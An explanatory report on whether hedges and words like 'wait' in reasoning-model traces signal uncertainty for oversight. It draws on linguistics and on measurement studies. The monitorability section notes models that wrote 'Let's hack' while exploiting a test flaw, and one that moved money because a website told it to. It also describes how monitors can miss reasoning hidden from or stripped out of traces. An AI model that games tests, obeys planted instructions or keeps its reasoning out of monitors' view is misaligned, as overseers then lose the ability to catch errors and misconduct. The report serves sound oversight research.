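# Hedges, uncertainty markers and discourse words as oversight signals in model reasoning

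## What are reasoning traces, hedges and discourse words?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words. A good part of it consists of non-mathematical words such as "maybe", "wait", "hmm", "so" and "alternatively", which in human writing show how sure the writer is and where the argument changes direction. People who oversee AI systems now check traces for signs of error or misconduct, often using a second model to read them, and some methods count these words as a measure of doubt.

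How useful that practice can be depends on whether the words carry information about the model, such as how likely its answer is to be wrong or which alternatives it considered. It also depends on whether that information is lost when developers push for shorter traces because long ones are slow and expensive.

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Early users got such models to reason in writing by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail one such training method, used for an experimental model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

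The model gets a prompt template with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It writes 16 attempts at each question. A simple program compares each mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs each piece of code against test cases. An attempt earns reward only for a correct answer and for proper use of the tags. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and four reach the right answer. Counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable, including any hesitations.

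DeepSeek-AI did not grade the reasoning itself during training, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its traces also grew longer as training went on, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning without being taught it.

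Later work has cast doubt on much of that story. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that DeepSeek's base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that more frequent self-reflection afterwards did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the model still almost never used the word. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage, "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can make the word more frequent in a model that already uses it, but it rarely introduces the word. The "wait"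 in a given trace may therefore be a stylistic habit the model picked up from its training data.

DeepSeek first trained the public version of DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore caution in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the model's human-like patterns may be due in large part to how the training data was selected.

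### A trace with its words labelled

This report covers four kinds of wording. A *hedge* weakens the writer's commitment to a claim ("maybe", "probably", "I think"). A *discourse marker* shows how the next piece of text relates to what came before ("so", "but", "however"). A *reflection word*, which some papers call a thinking token, interrupts or redirects the reasoning ("wait", "hmm", "alternatively"). A *verification phrase* signals a check ("let me verify", "substitute back").

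In an invented example, a shop raises the price of an 80-euro jacket by 25 per cent and later cuts it by 25 per cent. A model asked for the final price might write the following.

| Line | Trace | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The jacket starts at 80 euros, so a rise of 25 per cent makes it 100. | "so": discourse marker |
| 2 | Cutting 25 per cent again maybe brings it back to 80. | "maybe": hedge |
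| 3 | Wait, the cut applies to 100 and not to 80. | "Wait": reflection word |
| 4 | A quarter of 100 is 25, so the price is now 75. | "so": discourse marker |
| 5 | Alternatively, the cut might be 25 per cent of the old price, which gives 80. | "Alternatively": reflection word; "might": hedge |
| 6 | But shops take a discount off the current price, so I think 75 is right. | "But", "so": discourse markers; "I think": hedge |
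| 7 | Let me verify: 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 75. | "Let me verify": verification phrase |
| 8 | The answer is 75 euros. | none |

Three of the eight sentences contain a hedge, which gives a *hedging rate* of three eighths. A terse trace with the same answer could read:

> 80 × 1.25 = 100. 100 × 0.75 = 75. Answer: 75 euros.

The hedging rate is now zero. Every labelled word has gone, and so have the *function words*, the grammatical words with little content of their own ("the", "it", "and"). Both intermediate results survive. Losing the check in line 7 is harmless, since anyone can redo it. Losing lines 5 and 6 matters more, because line 5 gives a second reading of the question, under which the jacket costs 80 euros, and line 6 gives the reason for rejecting it. Without those lines, someone who had the second reading in mind can't learn from the trace why the answer looked wrong.

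Real traces can be much more repetitive than this. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce one in which DeepSeek-R1 has to add two bolts of blue fibre to half as many of white. The model writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", reaches the right answer of 3, and then rechecks the phrase "half that much" three times without changing anything. Taken at face value, the wording would suggest that the model found 2 + 1 difficult.

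The labels in the table can also overlap, since a linguist could fairly call "alternatively" a discourse marker as well. Models also differ in vocabulary. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens but opens sentences with "but" 98 times and with "perhaps" 28 times. A count of "wait" alone would suggest that this model rarely expresses doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a method that scores uncertainty from traces, accounts for these differences by building separate dictionaries of hedging and checking words for each model from that model's own output.

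### Why safety researchers want to read traces

The best-known case for reading traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. The paper proposes that an automated *monitor* (a monitor can also be a person) read a model's trace and flag suspicious behaviour, so that developers can block an action, replace it or look at it more closely. It argues that because the training recipe above rewards only the answer, it puts little direct pressure on the trace to look good. The trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat.

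They give two reasons to expect useful content in reasoning traces. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. While a transformer computes a token, information moves only upwards through the stack. It can return to the bottom only when the model writes a token and takes it in again as input. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the trace, which serves as working memory. People can normally read what is stored there because models learn from human text. The second reason is propensity, since models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This has already helped monitors. Models exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and one that followed a planted instruction wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

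The necessity argument applies much better to intermediate results than to hedges. In the jacket problem, a model may need to write down the 100, but it is hard to see why it would need to write "maybe". Unless such words themselves affect the calculation, a model expresses doubt only because it tends to, and Korbak and colleagues concede that monitoring based on propensity is "not generally robust".

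They also think this opportunity is fragile. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could pull traces away from readable English, since human text would shape them less. Developers might reward the trace directly for its style, inoffensiveness or brevity, and a *length penalty*, a training reward that favours shorter reasoning, could lead a model to skip important steps. Training can also affect traces indirectly. The same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training the answers to please a rater may change the traces too. Some newer architectures reason in continuous internal states and may not need words.

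Even an intact trace is limited evidence, because harmful reasoning can happen inside the network while the text looks innocent, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore want monitoring as an additional layer of safety, and warn against treating a clean trace as strong evidence that a model is safe.

### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A model's *verbalized confidence* is the probability it states when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also estimate its confidence without relying on that statement, using the probabilities it assigns to tokens, its hidden states or the agreement between its repeated answers. These estimates are called its *internal confidence*.

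*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states 80 per cent confidence each time. If eight answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Perfectly calibrated confidence can still be useless for finding errors. In the case with eight right answers, the stated confidence doesn't separate them from the two wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this point about any constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they sampled stated confidence from three open reasoning models, fewer than 5 per cent of the values fell below one half, and wrong answers clustered at the high values along with right ones. If stated confidence varies so little,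 it makes sense to look for doubt elsewhere in the text.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ability to separate right from wrong. It is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out:

AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ P(right = wrong)

A hedging rate can serve as the score, which need not be a probability. Answers with lower rates rank higher. If the traces of two right answers have hedging rates of 10 and 30 per cent, and the traces of two wrong answers have rates of 20 and 60 per cent, there are four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the lower rate in every pair except 30 against 20, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. If the 20 were also 30, that pair would tie and count as half, and the AUROC would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. An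 AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The constant score of 80 per cent gives 0.5.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for judging hedge counts. It tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. Verbalized confidence from a single answer reached an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other scientific and technical subjects and 0.69 in the humanities. Averaging it with the agreement between just two answers raised these figures to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75.

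### Monitorability and faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a trace reflects what determined the answer. It can't be measured directly, so each study uses a proxy. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Other studies intervene inside the network. Two papers that both report "faithfulness" may therefore have measured quite different things.

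*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores it by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, a coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The paper stresses that the result depends on the monitor as well as the trace. For example, a faithful trace in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that cannot read French. OpenAI, where the work originated, has since released part of the test suite and added results to the published documentation of several earlier models.

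*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two properties differed even without a language barrier. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed computer code for security flaws. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, matched the human verdict on the analysis only 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. In one case, the model attributed a memory overflow to null characters embedded in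 a string. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way.

For most safety purposes, monitorability is the property that matters. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that consistent faithfulness is a very demanding standard, which most safety analyses may not need. But a monitor may not receive the full trace, because some providers instead release a shortened version called a *thought summary*. Li and colleagues point out that summarising may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge confidence, though they did not test this.

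## What do hedges and hesitations signal in human language?

Language models learned "maybe", "I think" and "hmm" from human text, so it helps to know what a listener can infer when a person uses these words. Linguists and psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. They have good evidence that people tend to hesitate when something is difficult or their knowledge is weak, but they have also found that people hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt.

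### Hedging the content and hedging the commitment

The linguistic study of hedges goes back to *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973), an article first published in 1972 that dealt with truth rather than doubt. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had found that people rank robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better than penguins, while bats hardly count as birds. Lakoff concluded that many ordinary sentences are true to a degree, and modelled this with fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. In one illustration, a man of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and a man of 5 feet 11 inches to degree 0.8.

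In Lakoff's account, a hedge changes the degree to which a statement is true. "Sort of" raises low and middle values and reduces the highest ones to zero. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is therefore close to true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. Lakoff defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his list includes "very", "strictly speaking", "roughly" and "somewhat", but not "maybe" or "probably".

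Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may know all about penguins. George Lakoff also mentioned another use of hedges, crediting the linguist Robin Lakoff with the observation that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion. The speaker commits less strongly to the claim that Harry is coming, though the claim itself is no fuzzier.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, built a taxonomy on this difference. They studied doctors talking to one another in a large paediatric intensive-care unit, and found a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself, not only about ethics and feelings. In their taxonomy, *approximators* change the content of a claim, and *shields* change how strongly the speaker commits to it. Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, have since applied the taxonomy to interviews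 and political speeches. Each category has two subtypes, shown here with invented examples.

| Type | Example | What the hedge changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator: adaptor | "The baby has a sort of rash." | How well the category fits |
| Approximator: rounder | "The baby weighs about three kilos." | How exact the figure is |
| Shield: plausibility | "I think the baby weighs three kilos." | How committed the speaker is |
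| Shield: attribution | "According to the nurse, the baby weighs three kilos." | Who answers for the claim |

A doctor who has just read 3.04 kilos off the scale can say "about three kilos" with complete confidence, but "I think three kilos" would be odd because it expresses doubt. A measure of doubt should therefore count shields like "I think" and leave out approximators like "about", but a word list can't always separate the two. Some words also have uses that aren't hedges. "Around" is a rounder in "around three kilos" but a plain preposition in "a bandage around the arm".

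### Politeness and convention

"I think" and "perhaps" often have little to do with doubt. In *Writing Without Conviction?* (1996), the applied linguist Ken Hyland distinguished several motives for hedging in biology articles. A biologist may write "these results suggest" because the results don't support a stronger claim. The same phrase can protect the biologist's reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong. It can also be a courtesy that leaves colleagues room to judge for themselves. Hyland argued that one hedge can serve all of these purposes at once, so a reader usually cannot assign it to a single motive.

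Hedging also depends on a field's conventions. In *Stance and Engagement* (2005), Hyland counted hedges in 240 research articles from eight disciplines. Marketing articles had 20 per thousand words and mechanical engineering articles about 8. These counts can't separate the effect of convention from real differences in certainty. Some of the gap may reflect certainty, since consumer behavior is harder to predict than the behavior of steel beams. But young engineers also learn the style of engineering articles, and would probably hedge less than marketing scholars who were equally unsure.

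If one text has twice as many hedges as another, its writer may be less sure, more polite, or used to writing in a different genre.

### Discourse markers and repairs

Words such as "so", "but" and "however" have a different function. Deborah Schiffrin's *Discourse Markers* (1987), based on recorded conversations, described them as elements that bracket units of talk. Bruce Fraser, in *What Are Discourse Markers?* (1999), argued that their meaning is mainly procedural. In "The flat is small but it is cheap", "but" marks the second half as a contrast with the first, without adding a fact about the world or expressing uncertainty.

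A discourse marker can still show the structure of an argument, since "but" may introduce an objection and "so" a conclusion. To learn whether the speaker had doubts, though, a reader has to look at the segments on either side of the marker.

The expressions speakers use to correct themselves are closer than hedges to the "wait" of a reasoning trace. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, quote a man who says "Sunday the twenty-fifth, sorry twenty-fourth". The "sorry" marks the first date as an error and introduces the correction. In their theory, people talk on two tracks at once. The primary track carries the official business, here the date, and the *collateral* track carries comments on the performance, such as "sorry", "I mean" and, more controversially, "uh" and "um". Such a repair is better evidence than a hedge in one respect, because a reader can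 see both the rejected version and its replacement.

### Hesitation and the feeling of knowing

Experiments with quiz questions provide the most direct evidence that hesitation reflects knowledge. In *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each in a conversational setting, including what sport the Stanley Cup is awarded in. The students later rated their *feeling of knowing*, or how strongly they felt they would recognise the right answer, and took a recognition test. The weaker the feeling, the longer they had taken to answer, and the more often they had hedged, used a rising intonation or said "uh" or "um".

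All the correct answers were single words, so the students had no sentence to plan and the delays mainly reflected the search for the answer. Clark and Fox Tree report that answers without a filler (their neutral term for "uh" and "um") came 2.23 seconds after the end of the question. Answers with "uh" took only slightly longer, at 2.65 seconds, but those with "um" took 8.83 seconds, so "um" went with a much harder search.

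Listeners notice these signals. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the quiz and played the recorded responses to other people, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. They gave lower ratings to answers that came slowly or with rising intonation. The researchers also edited the recordings so that the same response came after one second or five, with either a filler or a silence of equal length. Listeners thought a speaker was less sure of an answer that followed "uh" or "um" than one that followed silence alone.

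The effect reversed when the response was "I don't know". A filler then made listeners think the speaker *more* likely to know the answer, presumably because someone who hesitates before giving up seems to have been searching for something. Listeners can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same "um" depending on what follows it, and a simple count of fillers would not show this difference.

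A later experiment, *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, found a similar effect outside quizzes. People who watched videos of speakers giving directions rated the fluent ones as more knowledgeable, and the speakers' gestures made no significant difference. Results like these measure the impression a speaker makes, so they don't show that the fluent speakers gave better directions.

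### Signals or symptoms?

Psychologists disagree about why people say "uh" and "um". One view is that speakers make these sounds automatically when they have trouble planning their speech. Clark and Fox Tree argue instead that they are English words, which speakers choose to announce a delay, using "uh" for a minor one and "um" for a major one.

Their main evidence was 3,904 fillers from recorded conversations among British adults, mostly academics. A further delay followed "um" 61 per cent of the time and "uh" 29 per cent. They also collected evidence that speakers control the words. Lecturers at Columbia University used 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more in the lectures. If fillers came automatically with every planning problem, the lecturers should have used more of them in the lectures. US presidents did not say "uh" or "um" once in the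 recorded inaugural speeches from 1940 to 1996.

On this theory, "um" means that a delay is coming, not that the speaker is uncertain. Listeners work out the reason for the delay from the situation. Clark and Fox Tree list 16 interpretations from earlier research and their own examples. A speaker may be searching for a word or doubting the answer, but may also be asking for help, being polite, trying to keep the floor or offering to give it up.

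*Uh and Um Revisited* (2005), by Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal, challenged the earlier measurements by timing the silences in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. In most cases no silence followed "uh" or "um", and where one did, its length was much the same after both. O'Connell and Kowal attributed the disagreement largely to method, because the earlier analysis relied on pauses as trained coders had heard them. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014) settled part of the dispute with a collection of telephone calls containing about 90,000 fillers. Silence followed "um" 74 per cent of the time and "uh" 49 per cent, but the silences had nearly identical distributions of length, so knowing which filler came before a pause barely helps predict how long it will last.

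Finlayson and Corley (2012), in *Disfluency in dialogue*, tested more directly whether hesitation is a signal. If people hesitate in order to inform a listener, they should hesitate less when they are alone. In two experiments, with 20 and 24 students, each participant named pictures both alone and in a matching game with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Some pictures were easy to name, such as a car, and others were hard, such as a llama. In the second experiment, all the pictures were blurred.

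Participants were disfluent much more often on hard pictures than on easy ones. In the first experiment, participants working alone were disfluent on 9 per cent of the easy pictures and 18 per cent of the hard ones. With a partner, the figures were 9 and 23 per cent, but the difference between working alone and with a partner was not statistically significant. The second experiment showed the same pattern at higher rates. Participants clearly did pay attention to their partner, though. In the first experiment, they used an unusual name for an object 47 per cent of the time after their partner had used it, against 11 per cent when they were alone and had not heard it.

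Finlayson and Corley think the simplest view is that disfluencies are by-products of difficulty, which listeners can use much as they infer fire from smoke. But they have little evidence on "uh" and "um", the two disputed words. Only 82 of the 690 disfluencies they recorded were "uh" or "um", 39 from people speaking alone and 43 from people with a partner. Most were silences or drawn-out syllables. They acknowledge that habit could also explain the result, since people do most of their talking to others and may keep signalling when alone.

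Research on listeners has not settled whether speakers use fillers such as "um" as deliberate signals. In *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010) tracked people's mouse movements as they looked for the picture a speaker was describing. After "um", listeners expected something new to that particular speaker, more strongly than when noise replaced the "um". They evidently treat fillers as signals, but this doesn't show that speakers intend them that way, because people also infer a cold from a cough that wasn't meant to communicate one.

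We don't need to know whether a speaker hesitates intentionally to use hesitation as a sign of difficulty, since both sides accept that the two tend to occur together. In practice, the evidence that speakers can control their fillers matters more. If lecturers and presidents can leave them out, then fluent speech is weak evidence of confidence. Writers have even more control. Clark and Fox Tree point out that experienced users of email and chat type "uh" and "um" deliberately, and a typed "um" doesn't fill a pause.

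### What number is "probably"?

A hedge can reflect real doubt and still leave the listener unsure how much. Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Kent proposed giving each term a numerical range, so that "probable" would mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12 points.

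Later research found that people agree only partly on what these words mean. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), compared 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others had put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the group averages differed only modestly. "Possible" was an exception and meant distinctly different things to different people. But a group average is little help in interpreting one speaker's "probably". David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, in *Consistency in Interpretation of Probabilistic Phrases* (1985), had people rank such phrases on three occasions. Each person's ranking was fairly stable, but the rankings differed from person to person.

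People also tend to read a word like "likely" as a higher probability when the event is common, so "snow is likely" suggests a higher chance in January than in October.

Comparing a speaker's hedges with other hedges by the same speaker is safer than comparing them with a general scale. If someone who usually says "probably" now says "possibly", a listener can reasonably infer that the speaker is less confident, but has much less basis for saying that the speaker's confidence fell from 75 per cent to 40.

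### Function words and lying

Hedges are a mixed signal. Less conspicuous words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, may be more reliable because speakers rarely think about them. *Lying Words* (2003), by Matthew Newman, James Pennebaker and colleagues, tested whether such words reveal lying. In five studies, people gave true and false accounts of matters such as their views on abortion or their feelings about friends, and a program counted the words in each category. Liars referred less to themselves and to others, used more negative emotion words, and used fewer "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without". The researchers interpreted the drop in exclusive words as a sign of simpler thinking, on the theory that inventing a story leaves less attention for fine distinctions.

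The program classified 67 per cent of the accounts correctly when the topic stayed the same and 61 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The effect is real, but too small to make the program a good lie detector. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies and the program was 61 per cent accurate on both lies and truths, it would flag 61 lies and 351 true statements, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged statements would be lies.

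Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 44 studies of computer-coded cues to lying in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (2015). Several expected differences between liars and people telling the truth held up, but the overall effect was small, and the cues varied with factors such as the type of event and the liar's motivation. Liars' wording was no more uncertain than that of people telling the truth. A person can lie without doubting the facts, so a lack of hedges is not evidence of honesty.

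### When a hedge is evidence

A hedge is evidence of doubt only if the speaker hedges more often when unsure than when sure. Suppose a writer is unsure of 30 claims in every 100, and hedges 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. The writer then hedges 18 claims they are unsure of and 14 they are sure of. A hedge therefore raises the chance that the writer is unsure of a claim from 30 per cent to 56 per cent (18 in 32), and the absence of a hedge lowers it to 18 per cent (12 in 68).

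A very polite writer might be unsure just as often but hedge 60 of every 100 claims. Of those 60, 18 are doubtful, which is 30 per cent, the same rate the reader would have assumed without the hedges. This writer hedges almost twice as often as the other, but the hedges provide no evidence about which claims are doubtful.

To test whether hedges track a writer's doubt, a study has to vary how hard the question is while keeping the writer, genre and audience the same. Finlayson and Corley did this for hesitation by giving the same people easy and hard pictures. Comparing engineers with marketing scholars would not work, because the writers would differ. People can also be sure and wrong, so even a sincere "maybe" helps find mistakes only if the speaker has more doubt when the answer is wrong. For a reasoning model, the corresponding test is whether its hedges rise and fall with its internal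 confidence when the style of the trace stays the same.

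## What do words such as "wait" and "maybe" do in a model's reasoning?

When a model writes "wait" and then corrects a mistake, the word may have prompted the correction, or it may only mark a correction that the model had already begun. Either way, the word could be useful to someone reading the trace. Researchers have investigated this by measuring what a model computes when it writes such words, and by stopping it from writing them.

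### Surprisal and entropy

Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The *surprisal* of the drawn token, measured in bits, is how unexpected it was:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Here p is the token's probability. If a model gives "wait" a probability of 0.88 and then writes it, the surprisal is about 0.18 bits. At a probability of 0.5, the surprisal is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

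*Entropy* is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model could have drawn, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the words that could appear at a position in the text, not only the one that does. If "wait" has a probability of 0.88 and "so" has the remaining 0.12, the entropy is 0.53 bits. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is one bit. If "wait" has 0.88 and twelve other words have 0.01 each, the surprisal of "wait" is 0.18 bits, the same as in the first example, but the entropy rises to 0.96 bits. A predictable word can therefore appear at a position with fairly high entropy.

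### Forking tokens

At most positions in a reasoning trace, the model's next token is almost certain. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, solve AIME problems and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them. Only 20 per cent exceeded 0.672, which is about 0.97 bits if the researchers used natural logarithms, as most machine-learning software does. At those positions, the next token was about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so.

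The researchers then averaged the entropy for each frequent token. The averages were highest for words that connect one piece of reasoning to the next, including "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", and lowest for word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. They called the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because the model could continue in different directions from them.

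To test whether these forks matter, the researchers changed the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it rises. Lowering it only at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. They also used reinforcement learning to update the model on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked about as well as training on every token for the 8-billion-parameter model, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score by 11 points more than training on every token did.

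This is good evidence that choices at high-entropy positions affect the result, but it is little evidence about "wait" in particular. The researchers selected positions by entropy, so their forks include many instances of "thus" and "suppose", and some instances of "wait" may not be forks. A fork is also not necessarily a moment of doubt about the answer. A model choosing between "so" and "thus" can have high entropy even if both words lead to the same next step. This is a reason to be careful about using the number of forks as a confidence score.

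Hesitation words tend to be among the likely next tokens more often at high-entropy positions, where the model is less certain what comes next. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two reasoning models, using a list of 50 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". At least one of these words was among the 20 most probable next tokens two to four times as often at high-entropy positions as at other positions.

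### Mutual-information peaks

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model's hidden state reveals about the correct answer, whereas entropy concerns the next word. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits. A hidden state that rules out two of them leaves one bit of uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the answer.

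Mutual information is hard to compute for hidden states with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers used a substitute that measures statistical dependence. For 100 competition mathematics problems, they compared the hidden state at each token with the model's representation of the correct solution. The values were mostly low and steady, but they peaked sharply at between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent of tokens, depending on the model.

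The researchers then converted the hidden state at each peak into the word the model was most likely to write next. In several models, common results were "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", but "Let", "Okay" and "The" were also frequent. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from Alibaba, the leading words included "To", "we" and "the", the last of which does not suggest reflection.

Qian and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance of error:

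chance of error ≤ ½ (uncertainty about the answer − information in the hidden states)

With two bits of uncertainty and 1.5 bits of information, a model that makes the best possible use of its hidden states is wrong at most 25 per cent of the time. However, the information in this formula is a running total, to which each hidden state adds only what the earlier ones did not contain. The peaks come from measuring each state separately, so a peak at "Hmm" could repeat information from 50 tokens earlier and would then not lower the limit on the error rate at all.

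A person reading the trace can't use the peaks directly either, because the information is in the hidden state and not in the word "Hmm". They would also need to know the correct answer in advance to find a peak.

### Why is "wait" often so predictable?

Models can find "wait" easy to predict, which suggests that the word doesn't always mark a real decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 6,023 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1. The responses contained an average of 106 reflection words each, and 37 per cent of these words were "wait". In the 100 responses with the most "waits", the model had given the word an average probability of 0.88 at the positions where it wrote it.

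That figure comes from 492 instances, not the whole collection. That count is also hard to reconcile with the other numbers, since 37 per cent of 106 is about 39 "waits" per response, while 492 in 100 responses is only about five. Any such average will be high, because models tend to write a word where it is probable. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.9 at ten positions and 0.1 at ten others. The model will write it about nine times at the first ten and once at the others, so the average probability of the "waits" it writes is 0.82, although the average over all 20 positions is 0.5.

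The result is therefore compatible with the work on forking tokens, which used a different model and averaged entropy instead of probability. "Wait" can be almost certain to come next in some places and only one of several plausible next words in others.

A predictable "wait" can still be informative to a reader, who doesn't see the probabilities, depending on what made it predictable. For example, the model may have just made a mistake. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving versions of OLMo-3 the first steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checking whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it followed 73.7 per cent of the openings with an error and 25.4 per cent of those without. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1 and 19.9 per cent.

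Since the two openings differed only in the error, the error must have caused the extra "wait"s. But the word is far from conclusive evidence of a mistake. If one opening in ten contained a mistake, seeing "wait" in the trained model's reasoning would raise the chance of a mistake from 10 to 24 per cent. Kou and colleagues tested only simple inserted errors, and a model may be worse at noticing its own.

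A model may also write "wait" because it has just written it. Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that did not contain the word. This made another "wait" about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. The probability may still have been low, since a 100-fold increase from one in 100,000 would bring it to only one in 1,000. But if one "wait" makes the next more likely, ten in a row are much weaker evidence of trouble than ten independent warnings.

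### A "wait" before or after the answer is settled

A word such as "wait" can come before a model has found the answer or long afterwards. To separate the two cases, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut a trace off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability usually rose in one sudden jump. They placed the jump where the average over four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four.

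They call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* "wait" and one after it a *recall* "wait". In the jacket problem from the first section, the jump would probably come when the model works out that a quarter of 100 is 25. The "wait" just before that, where the model notices that the cut applies to 100 and not to 80, is a rethink "wait". If the model wrote "Wait, let me double-check" after reaching 75 euros, that would be a recall "wait".

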